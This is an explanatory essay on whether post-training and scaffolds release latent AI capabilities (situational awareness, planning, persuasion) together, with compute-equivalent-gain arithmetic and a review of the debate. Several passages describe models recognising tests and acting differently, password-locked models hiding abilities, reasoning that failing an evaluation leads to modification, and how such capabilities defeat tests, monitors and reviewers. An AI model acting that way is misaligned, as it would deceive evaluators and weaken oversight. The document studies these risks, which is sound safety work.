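# Whether post-training and scaffolding release several latent AI capabilities at once

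## Latent capabilities, how they are released, and what it means for gaps to close

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as such models. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and reason at length, and often run them inside programs that let them search the web, edit files and work on one task for hours. Each addition brings out abilities that the original text predictor seldom shows. Occasionally, a new training method or a better surrounding program raises a model's scores within months, even though the underlying model has not grown.

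How broad such jumps are is an open question. Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in), planning and persuasion all bear on the safety of AI systems. One jump might bring out all three, so that developers encounter them at nearly the same time. Or each jump might bring out some capabilities but not others, in which case the gaps between their arrivals would remain or even grow. Assessing these possibilities requires knowing what the later stages of training do to a model and what would count as a gap getting shorter.

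### From a base model to a working agent

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the usual measure of progress with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average of this score over many words is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. The result of pretraining is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge about facts, languages, code and styles of argument but does not reliably answer questions.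 Given a question, it may continue with four more, because exam papers list questions one after another.

The companies with the strongest models publish little about their training, so the effect of each stage is easier to see in Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all its data and intermediate versions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their 32-billion-parameter model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then did two parallel training runs of 100 billion tokens each on richer material and merged the results. This second step, which they call midtraining, raised the model's composite mathematics score from 48.4 to 69.7. The midtraining material included instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A base model may therefore already have been trained on instructions, and some of what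 post-training appears to release comes from material that developers added shortly before.

The next stage, instruction tuning, continues the same prediction training on a far smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Its main effect is to make the model answer requests by default. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, the example answers contained long chains of thought. The base model solved 43.8% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the tuned model solved 95.6%. The two tests used different settings and the tuned model wrote much longer answers, so the difference reflects both training and more computation at answer time.

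Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. This mostly shapes style, tone and helpfulness, though it also raised some of Olmo 3's reasoning scores. Reasoning training then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, writes that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, developed long chains of reasoning even though its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, with no credit for good intermediate steps.

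Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the 2026 paper *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, roughly 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts. This difference makes it natural to suspect that the later stages rearrange what the model already has more than they add to it. The difference in calendar time is smaller. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the 32-billion-parameter base model and 9 on post-training, and later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer chips.

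Scores from the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in percent, show what moved after each stage:

| Benchmark | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reasoning training | Longer reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
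| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat answers) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Mathematics and instruction-following scores rose, broad exam knowledge barely changed, and factual recall ended slightly lower than it began. The chat score rose with preference training, then fell back to its earlier level. Some weaknesses persist through every stage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tracks how well Olmo 3 judges the sources it reads. The model's score for distinguishing coherent from incoherent descriptions of a method rose from 0.44 after instruction tuning to 0.61 after the longest reinforcement learning run, with a dip in between. Its score on the matching measure for fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06, so it still barely noticed them.

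The remaining two steps don't change the parameters. Inference-time compute is the computation a model spends on a task when someone uses it, such as a longer chain of thought or many attempts from which a vote or a checker picks one. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Extra thinking does not help every model. Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to think longer. Long chains of thought became useful only with reasoning training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of that training from the effect of inference-time compute. One way to separate them is to insert an empty thinking section before a reasoning model answers, so that the same parameters must do without the reasoning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses this method.

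A scaffold is the program around the model. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, runs any command in the reply, sends back the result, and repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. It may keep notes in files, since a model's working memory is limited. A model that can write a correct program one time in three becomes much more useful when it can run the program, see the error and try again. Raschka says roughly that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the scaffold (he calls it the harness) lets the model apply it.

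### How compute moved from pretraining to post-training

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, for years, most language models used about 100 times as much compute before post-training as during it. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The factor of ten is rough and varies by benchmark.

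OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still beat it at coding and search. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to the bigger model because it lacked the time. Post-training at that size needed experiments and data that OpenAI did not yet have, and it was under pressure from competitors. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

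Anthropic has since published numbers that illustrate this, pairing each model's pretraining loss with its score on an index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than either, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.904 and 0.902, but it scored 137, below o3, which had more reasoning training. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduces the table with the GPT-4.5 figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

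Two chief scientists interpret this sort of evidence with different emphases. Pachocki (2026), of OpenAI, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many later techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Loss also does not capture reasoning at answer time, because a chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity, according to OpenAI's account as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The two positions are compatible as far as they go, since loss can be the best single measure of what a base model has to offer and still fail to reflect a 22-point jump on the capability index.

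The shift was not permanent. Epoch AI had expected it to end because post-training compute was growing so fast (tenfold every four months, on one estimate) that it would soon stop being a small part of the budget. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run to date, using more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

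### Latent capabilities, and the difference between ability and tendency

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but that a small intervention can bring out. Elicitation is the use of prompting, training, inference-time compute or a scaffold to bring out such an ability. An elicitation jump is a sudden rise in shown capability caused by elicitation rather than by a larger pretraining run.

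Researchers have tried to measure how little training it takes to release a latent capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* let fine-tuning change only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the performance difference between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, and it is more natural to think that they select one the model already has.

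*Bits That Count* measures the same thing as the number of bits of generalizable information a model absorbs while it improves. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a related method to detect whether a model already has a behaviour. It fine-tunes the suspect model for 100 steps with only a random fraction of its parameters trainable, divides its score by the score it reaches with all of them trainable, and compares this ratio with those of similarly sized control models that the experimenters believe lack the behaviour. A model that needs far fewer trainable parameters than the controls to reach a similar ratio probably had the behaviour already.

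The line between "latent" and "new" capabilities is partly a matter of choice, because recovery rises along a smooth logistic curve as the number of free parameters grows. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) provides some direct evidence of what fine-tuning does inside a model. It reports that, in controlled settings, ordinary fine-tuning changed pretrained capabilities only minimally, and that further fine-tuning could revive a capability that seemed lost. But those tasks were artificial, and the reinforcement learning of 2026 is a much heavier intervention.

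Failing to see an ability in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. Testing which elicitation methods work requires a model with a hidden ability that the experimenter knows about, so they train models that reveal certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* observes that simple prompting often fails to show all a model can do. It also uses passwords, training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains one.

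Capability also differs from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. Greater capability raises the chance of success on a task or leaves it unchanged, whereas a propensity such as risk aversion can be too weak or too strong for the task, so the right amount is an interval. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model that covers both and includes a standard model of capability as a special case.

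A small experiment shows how far a model's default behaviour can differ from what it is able to do. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three commercial models wrote stories and solutions to problems 300 times, and never resolved them by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without a cause. When asked directly for such endings, the same models produced them in 80% to 87% of attempts. That ability is unsurprising, but a test of default behaviour alone would have given a score of zero, and a slight change in training that made the models more inclined to write such endings would have looked like a sudden new capability. The same confusion can affect any measurement of whether a model has become persuasive or aware of being tested.

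### Situational awareness, planning and persuasion

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, such as a test or real use, and its ability to act on that knowledge. Suppose an agent doing routine office work finds an unprotected file of the directors' passwords. In its chain of thought, it notes that the company does not seem to exist outside these documents and that the find is suspiciously convenient. It concludes that this is probably a test and leaves the file alone. This does not show whether it would have done the same at a real company.

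Planning is the ability to choose and order actions toward a distant goal, and to revise them when something fails. For example, an agent moving a firm's customer records to a new database might make a backup, try the move on a copy, find that the dates come out wrong, and fix the conversion before moving the original records.

Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. To measure it, an experimenter can ask people how strongly they support a new tax, let them talk with a model about it for ten minutes, ask again, and compare the change with that of people who talked about something else. A model may be very persuasive and still give balanced answers unless someone asks it to argue a side.

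The timing of these capabilities matters because each defeats a different safeguard. Developers test models before release on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which situational awareness undermines. Monitors that inspect an agent's actions one by one can miss a plan whose steps all look harmless. Human reviewers back up both the tests and the monitors, but a persuasive model can win them over. If situational awareness arrives first and alone, developers discover that their tests have become unreliable while the monitors and reviewers still work, which gives them time to find a fix if they use it. If all the capabilities arrive at once, the safeguards meant to back one another up fail together, before anyone has had practice handling the failure of even one.

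Some proposals try to create the time by agreement between laboratories. Pachocki suggests that they adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a given milestone. According to Lorica, Anthropic's reply includes the worry that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A limit on loss would not catch a jump in capability that came from elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommends a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a capability level below the dangerous one to leave room for whatever later enhancements might unlock. The size of the buffer should depend on how much elicitation can add.

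### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains from elicitation are hard to compare across tests, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge quiz are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Calculating it takes four steps.

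1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach that higher performance.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If a model without a web browser would need five times the training compute to match a model with one, the browser provides a gain of 5. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

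The measure is limited to one benchmark and one family of models. A gain of 5 on a quiz does not make the model as good overall as five times the compute would, because more pretraining tends to help across many tasks, while many enhancements help in only one area. Researchers can often give only a lower bound, because nobody has trained the larger unaided model that step 3 requires. The gain can also depend on scale. For example, step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more.

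### The arithmetic of gaps

With this currency one can say what it means for a gap to close. Let C be pretraining compute. Let Tᵢ be the threshold for capability i, the compute at which it would appear with no elicitation at all, and let Gᵢ be the compute-equivalent gain that elicitation gives to that capability. The capability appears when

Gᵢ × C ≥ Tᵢ,

which is to say when C reaches Tᵢ/Gᵢ. The distance between two capabilities i and j, as a ratio of pretraining compute, is therefore (Tⱼ/Tᵢ) × (Gᵢ/Gⱼ). If compute grows fourfold a year, a ratio R takes ln R / ln 4 years.

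In a purely hypothetical case, the thresholds are 1 for situational awareness, 10 for planning and 30 for persuasion. Real capabilities do not appear at a single threshold, and nobody knows their order, but the simplification is harmless here. Without elicitation, planning appears 1.66 years after situational awareness (a 10× gap), and persuasion appears 0.79 years after planning (a 3× gap).

Suppose compute has reached 3, about nine and a half months after situational awareness appeared, and someone finds a method with a gain of 10 on every capability. Effective compute, the product of gain and compute, rises from 3 to 30, and planning and persuasion appear on the same day. Without the method, planning would have taken another ten months to appear and persuasion another twenty.

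Whether a method releases several capabilities at once depends a good deal on luck. Had the method come at C = 2, effective compute would have risen to 20, enough for planning but not for persuasion. Persuasion would have followed about three and a half months later. In general, a uniform jump by a factor J takes a model past both thresholds only if J is larger than the ratio between them and the jump comes when the model is below the lower threshold but within a factor of J of the higher one. For a jump of 10 over planning and persuasion, that window runs from C = 3 to C = 10, again about ten months. The jump would have to exceed 30 to release all three capabilities in one step.

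Such a jump also doesn't bring the capabilities still to come any closer together. It only makes them all arrive earlier. For example, a capability with a threshold of 90, three times that of persuasion, needs C = 9 after the jump, when compute stands at 3. It arrives 0.79 years after persuasion, the same gap as without the jump.

If the same uniform gain of 10 instead arrives gradually over the two years after situational awareness appears, the ratios between the thresholds stay at 10× and 3×, and no two capabilities appear on the same day. The intervals between capabilities shorten for a while, because effective compute now grows about 12.6-fold a year instead of fourfold. Planning appears eleven months after situational awareness, and persuasion five months after planning. After the two years, growth falls back to fourfold a year and the intervals return to their previous lengths.

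Unequal gains change the gaps between capabilities. If elicitation is equivalent to a 3× increase in compute for situational awareness and a 10× increase for planning, but does nothing for persuasion, then situational awareness requires 1/3 unit of compute, planning 1 and persuasion 30. The gap between situational awareness and planning shrinks from 10× to 3×, while the gap between planning and persuasion widens from 3× to 30×. The time between the first and last arrivals grows from 2.45 years to 3.25.

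| Case | Compute at which situational awareness, planning and persuasion appear | Situational awareness to planning | Planning to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No elicitation | 1, 10, 30 | 10× (1.66 years) | 3× (0.79 years) |
| Uniform gain of 10, in place from the start | 0.1, 1, 3 | 10× (1.66 years) | 3× (0.79 years) |
| Sudden uniform gain of 10 at C = 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 3× (0.79 years) | 1× (same day) |
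| Unequal gains of 3, 10 and 1, in place from the start | 0.33, 1, 30 | 3× (0.79 years) | 30× (2.45 years) |

The estimates in years are less reliable than the ratios because they assume that compute grows fourfold a year. That rate has some basis. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, from Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its total computing power in both 2024 and 2025, though that total also includes computing power used to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which would shorten the time to close a 10× gap to 17 months. But two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models had used less than three times its compute, and at that pace the same gap would take more than five years to close.

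Better algorithms complicate the conversion further. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that, according to one of Anthropic's founders, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Raw compute alone is plainly a poor measure of progress, and C is better read as compute adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. A period of faster pretraining progress shortens every interval in years without changing the ratios.

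Two different things can therefore look like a closing gap. In a joint crossing, one large jump at the right moment carries a model over several thresholds at once but does not change the underlying spacing. A lasting change in distance occurs when elicitation improves one capability more than another, and it persists for as long as the gains remain unequal. A joint crossing may well be worse for a developer on the day of the jump, since it leaves no time to learn from one failure before the next. A list of arrival dates cannot show which has happened, so the gain for each capability has to be estimated separately, on base models of several sizes.

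## The view that one jump releases many capabilities together

Someone who expects situational awareness, planning and persuasion to arrive together might argue as follows.

1. Pretraining leaves a model with a broad reserve of ability that it does not use by default.
2. Reasoning is general, so a model that gets better at inference about mathematics also gets better at inference about other things, including itself.
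3. Some habits of thought pay off in almost any task, so training on many different tasks keeps teaching the same few habits.

If all three premises hold, teaching a model to reason well improves its access to the whole reserve of latent capabilities, and every capability that depends on reasoning improves within the same few months. In terms of compute-equivalent gain, the claim is that Gᵢ is large and roughly equal for every capability. The premises come from different writers, some of whom were not thinking about dangerous capabilities.

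### A reserve of unused ability

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Allen Institute for AI's open models, defends the first premise in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), an article in his newsletter Interconnects. He thinks of post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours already in the base model, and he compares it to Formula 1. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during the season than from a new chassis. As an example from his own work, he cites OLMoE, a small open model. His team raised its average evaluation score from 35 to 48 between the first and second instruction-tuned versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

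The example is slightly weaker evidence because Lambert counts midtraining, which adds new material, as part of post-training. Some of OLMoE's 13 points may come from teaching the model something new rather than eliciting what it could already do.

Lambert's argument from the amount of data is better. One earlier project fine-tuned a model on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, and he says reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can far surpass its results. A few thousand problems don't contain much mathematics, so the model is probably using mathematics it learned earlier. It does practice more than a few thousand times, though, because it attempts each problem many times. Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. But he thinks eliciting existing skills is so much more efficient than teaching new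 ones that it will dominate in the near future.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) calls this kind of progress "unhobbling". A person who had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and until recently that was how people used language models. Unhobbling covers whatever removes such handicaps without a better base model: preference training, step-by-step reasoning, scaffolds, tools, and longer working memory. His most useful figures come from METR, which evaluates AI models, because they compare versions of the same base model. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolds later raised the score to nearly 40%.

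Aschenbrenner expected a much larger jump from longer thinking. At the time, GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal several months. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct its errors well enough to use that many tokens. To estimate the gain, he used a result from the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play substitutes for 10 times more training. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in thinking would equal roughly a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining, or about the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

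A gain of 1,000 on every capability would make joint release very likely. In the hypothetical case with thresholds at 1, 10 and 30, it would move a model past all three from almost any starting point. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from the first reasoning models was only about 10. Aschenbrenner warned that the error bars were large and that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for latent capabilities inside the base model. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes it to take that step. They then had the base model write solutions to mathematics problems. Wherever the two models predicted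 different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activity to choose which direction to apply.

For four models that had learned to reason purely through reinforcement learning, these hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model, with pushes on only 5% to 12% of tokens. This suggests that the base models could already perform the steps and mainly needed to learn when to use them. The hybrids closed only 11% of the gap for models trained to imitate another model's chains of thought, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, whose developers combined imitation with reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3's developers did. The clearest evidence for a reserve therefore comes from models trained to reason purely through reinforcement learning, which are rather unusual.

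None of this shows that models also have latent abilities in persuasion or self-knowledge, though it would be odd if they did not, because the pretraining text is full of arguments, negotiations, plans and discussions of AI. Aschenbrenner also cites a result from outside mathematics and code, in which human raters liked a small model with preference training about as much as a model over 100 times larger without it. Step-by-step prompting can improve results on mathematics and reasoning problems as much as a more than 10-fold increase in compute. Because these gains came from two different interventions, they support the idea that models have a broad range of latent abilities, but they don't show that any one method releases all of them.

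### From mathematics to the model itself

The second premise has its fullest defence in Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*. Rules of inference do not depend on subject matter. The step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" is as sound when P is "I am being evaluated" as when P is "it is raining". Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers can't improve a model's reasoning about the outside world and leave its reasoning about itself as it was. They describe three routes to situational awareness:

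- Deduction derives conclusions from what the model already knows about AI systems and about itself.
- Induction picks up patterns across interactions. For example, evaluators probe edge cases more methodically than ordinary users do.
- Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, starts from what the model observes about itself. A model that has a knowledge cutoff and no memory of earlier conversations might conclude that it is a language model trained on a fixed body of text.

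Sahoo and colleagues' main example of deduction is a model working out how it was trained. The model reasons that systems trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, strongly match human preferences. It notices that its own outputs consistently do too, and concludes that it was probably trained with RLHF. In a second chain, the model reasons that safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions and that this conversation follows the same pattern, so it is probably a safety evaluation. A third chain builds on the second. Developers retrain or withhold systems that fail evaluations, so failing this one could lead to the model's modification. Sahoo and colleagues think that a weak reasoner manages only the first chain, while a strong one links several and reaches conclusions it could act on.

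The first chain can work well as an inference to the best explanation, but it is not a valid deduction. Even if all RLHF systems have a property, other systems may have it too. For example, a model could acquire the same manner by imitating another assistant's answers. Suppose a model initially assigns a 50% probability to having had RLHF, and 90% of systems with RLHF behave as it does. If 30% of other systems do too, its estimate should rise to 75%. If only 3% do, it should rise to 97%. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of how AI systems are made, which comes largely from pretraining. Better reasoning helps a model use this knowledge but cannot replace it.

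Sahoo and colleagues also propose that the three routes reinforce one another. If δ stands for the improvement in each mode of reasoning, situational awareness rises in proportion to

(1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1.

Improving all three modes by 20% gives a 73% gain, whereas improving one by 60% gives only 60%. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, and the paper argues for its conclusion without measuring it. Sahoo and colleagues propose a "Mirror Test", a set of tasks to give a model before and after any training that improves its reasoning. The test would supply the missing measurement, but they did not run it. They also do not claim that current models are dangerously aware of their situation.

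Their formal argument also has a gap. A neural network may not learn to apply a rule of inference everywhere, even if the rule is valid everywhere. Sahoo and colleagues answer that the same parameters process every subject, but sharing parameters does not guarantee equal improvement. Their theorem shows only that situational awareness will not fall when reasoning improves, and will rise if the improvement is large enough. A 10-fold gain in mathematics with a 1.1-fold gain in situational awareness would satisfy the theorem, even though one capability would have improved far more than the other.

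### Habits that pay off everywhere

The third premise appears in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that many different training scenarios teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares this to arithmetic, where a few simple laws underlie countless facts about pooling and dividing apples. The steps that Venhoff and colleagues found fit this description, since checking a result and setting a subgoal are useful well beyond mathematics.

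*Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model of how one such habit, thinking about what will earn reward rather than just doing things that happen to earn it, could spread. Every kind of task can reinforce a habit that works in all of them, whereas a trick that works in only one kind is reinforced only there. In the model, more diverse reinforcement learning therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to win out. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If real training behaves like this, adding more kinds of tasks would make models think more alike and push them towards reasoning about their own situation.

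### The sharp left turn

Soares goes well beyond the claim that one jump releases many capabilities together. He expects that at some point an AI will generalise so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expects that its alignment, meaning the goals and restraints that developers trained into it, will not generalise in the same way, and he calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that good thinking has a common structure that many kinds of training lead towards, but that nothing comparable draws an AI's goals towards what its developers want.

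His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped apes to leave descendants, and the humans that resulted went to the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. They also invented condoms, which prevent conception. On this view, one underlying change produced many capabilities that natural selection had never targeted, and the original "goal" of leaving descendants did not carry over.

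Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human jump differently. An animal learns throughout its life, and nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't discard learning on anything like this scale, so they couldn't make a comparable gain by starting to keep it. Pope adds that human abilities became broad because science and culture kept widening what people could learn from. He therefore thinks evolution gives no reason to expect AI to become general suddenly without broader training data.

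Pope's reply weakens the analogy more than the case for joint release. The unhobbling argument rests on measurements of actual models, and it requires only a reserve of latent capability worth a factor of ten or a thousand, not the vast one that culture unlocked. Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which prompted a rebuttal. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* interprets Pope as showing that the human case supports nobody's forecast, which is different from showing that AI progress will be smooth.

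Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, objects that passing on ideas is only part of how humans advance. People also judge which ideas make sense, in any field, and build on those that do. An AI that could do all of this might go far beyond its training data, but Byrnes thought the public models of early 2025 could not do so to any significant degree.

A commenter on Soares's post raised a problem that also applies to the third premise. Matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to harness enormous amounts of energy did not enable people to create piles of matter. Two capabilities can share a structure and still appear at very different times.

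### What the view predicts

The most direct prediction of this view is that reasoning training should raise a model's scores for situational awareness, planning and persuasion together, by similar compute-equivalent amounts. Researchers can test this by comparing versions of the same base model before and after the training. Comparisons between unrelated models are less informative because bigger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, a pattern that researchers summarise as a general factor.

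If this view is right, situational awareness should also rise when nobody trains for it. A model rewarded only for correct answers in mathematics and code should get better at recognising tests, and perhaps start metagaming, or reasoning about how its work is graded. A fair test of this prediction would have to leave out training text that tells the model what it is.

Finally, the view predicts that some releases will cross several thresholds at once. This is its most alarming prediction and the least useful as a test. Joint crossings depend heavily on timing, so a run of releases that each cross one threshold would not refute the view. A release that crosses three would not confirm it either, because developers often combine months of separate improvements in one release.

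The second premise is the weakest. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raises a base model's scores on a suite of reasoning tests, including logic puzzles, but those tests also have answers that a computer can check. The evidence for broad gains is weaker outside such areas. Byrnes repeats a report, without vouching for it, that OpenAI's o1 and similar models improved on new science and mathematics problems but got slightly worse at poetry. Olmo 3's chat score fell during its reasoning training while its mathematics score rose.

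Persuasion is the hardest case for the premise, because success depends on how a person reacts, and a reward for correct answers doesn't measure that. Recognising a test is closer to mathematics, since it often means drawing the right conclusion from a few clues. The premise could therefore hold for situational awareness and much of planning but fail for persuasion. A jump in reasoning would then bring the first two closer together in time, and persuasion would arrive later.

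## The view that gains are selective and the gaps remain

Many AI researchers expect lopsided results of this kind to be typical. They think elicitation brings out the capabilities that developers can train and check, and does little for the rest. Gᵢ would be large for mathematics and coding, smaller for planning, and close to 1 for persuasion. Each new method would widen some of the gaps.

Their usual word for the pattern is "jagged". Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023 because AI did some work very well and other work badly, in ways that didn't match what people find hard. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Mollick writes that better models may change the shape of the frontier, "but jaggedness remains". He returned to the point in a 2026 interview, Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, while explaining that everything is "downstream of AI abilities".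 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives an example in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. The best models can restructure a 100,000-line program, yet may advise someone who wants to wash a car to walk to the car wash because it is only 50 metres away.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats Aschenbrenner as the clearest example of the opposite view. Aschenbrenner's best-known chart labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at nearly everything, but she wants more attention to the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them.

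### Someone has to compute the reward

Reinforcement learning works only if a developer can score every attempt. In competition mathematics, a short program compares the final answer with an answer key, and in coding, it runs a set of tests. Karpathy wrote that verifiability is now the "most predictive feature" of which tasks AI will master (quoted in Willison, 2025). Progress on other tasks, he added, must come from imitation or from the "neural net magic of generalization" (republished by MarketNews).

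The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this "verifier's law". The ease of training AI on a task, according to Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, depends on five properties:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check closely tracks real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, and don't just pass or fail.

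Persuasion does well on the last of these, since a survey can measure how far someone's opinion moved. It does badly on speed and scale. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 of its own answers in roughly three hours. If each answer had been a ten-minute conversation with a person about a new tax, the run would have taken over 10,000 hours of people's time, or about five years of full-time work. The reward would also have been noisy, because people's survey answers shift for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

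Some planning tasks are easier to check than others. A computer can check whether an agent moved a database without losing records, but Toner points out that it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. Developers could easily compute a reward for situational awareness, such as recognizing a test, because they know the right answer, but they have little reason to offer one.

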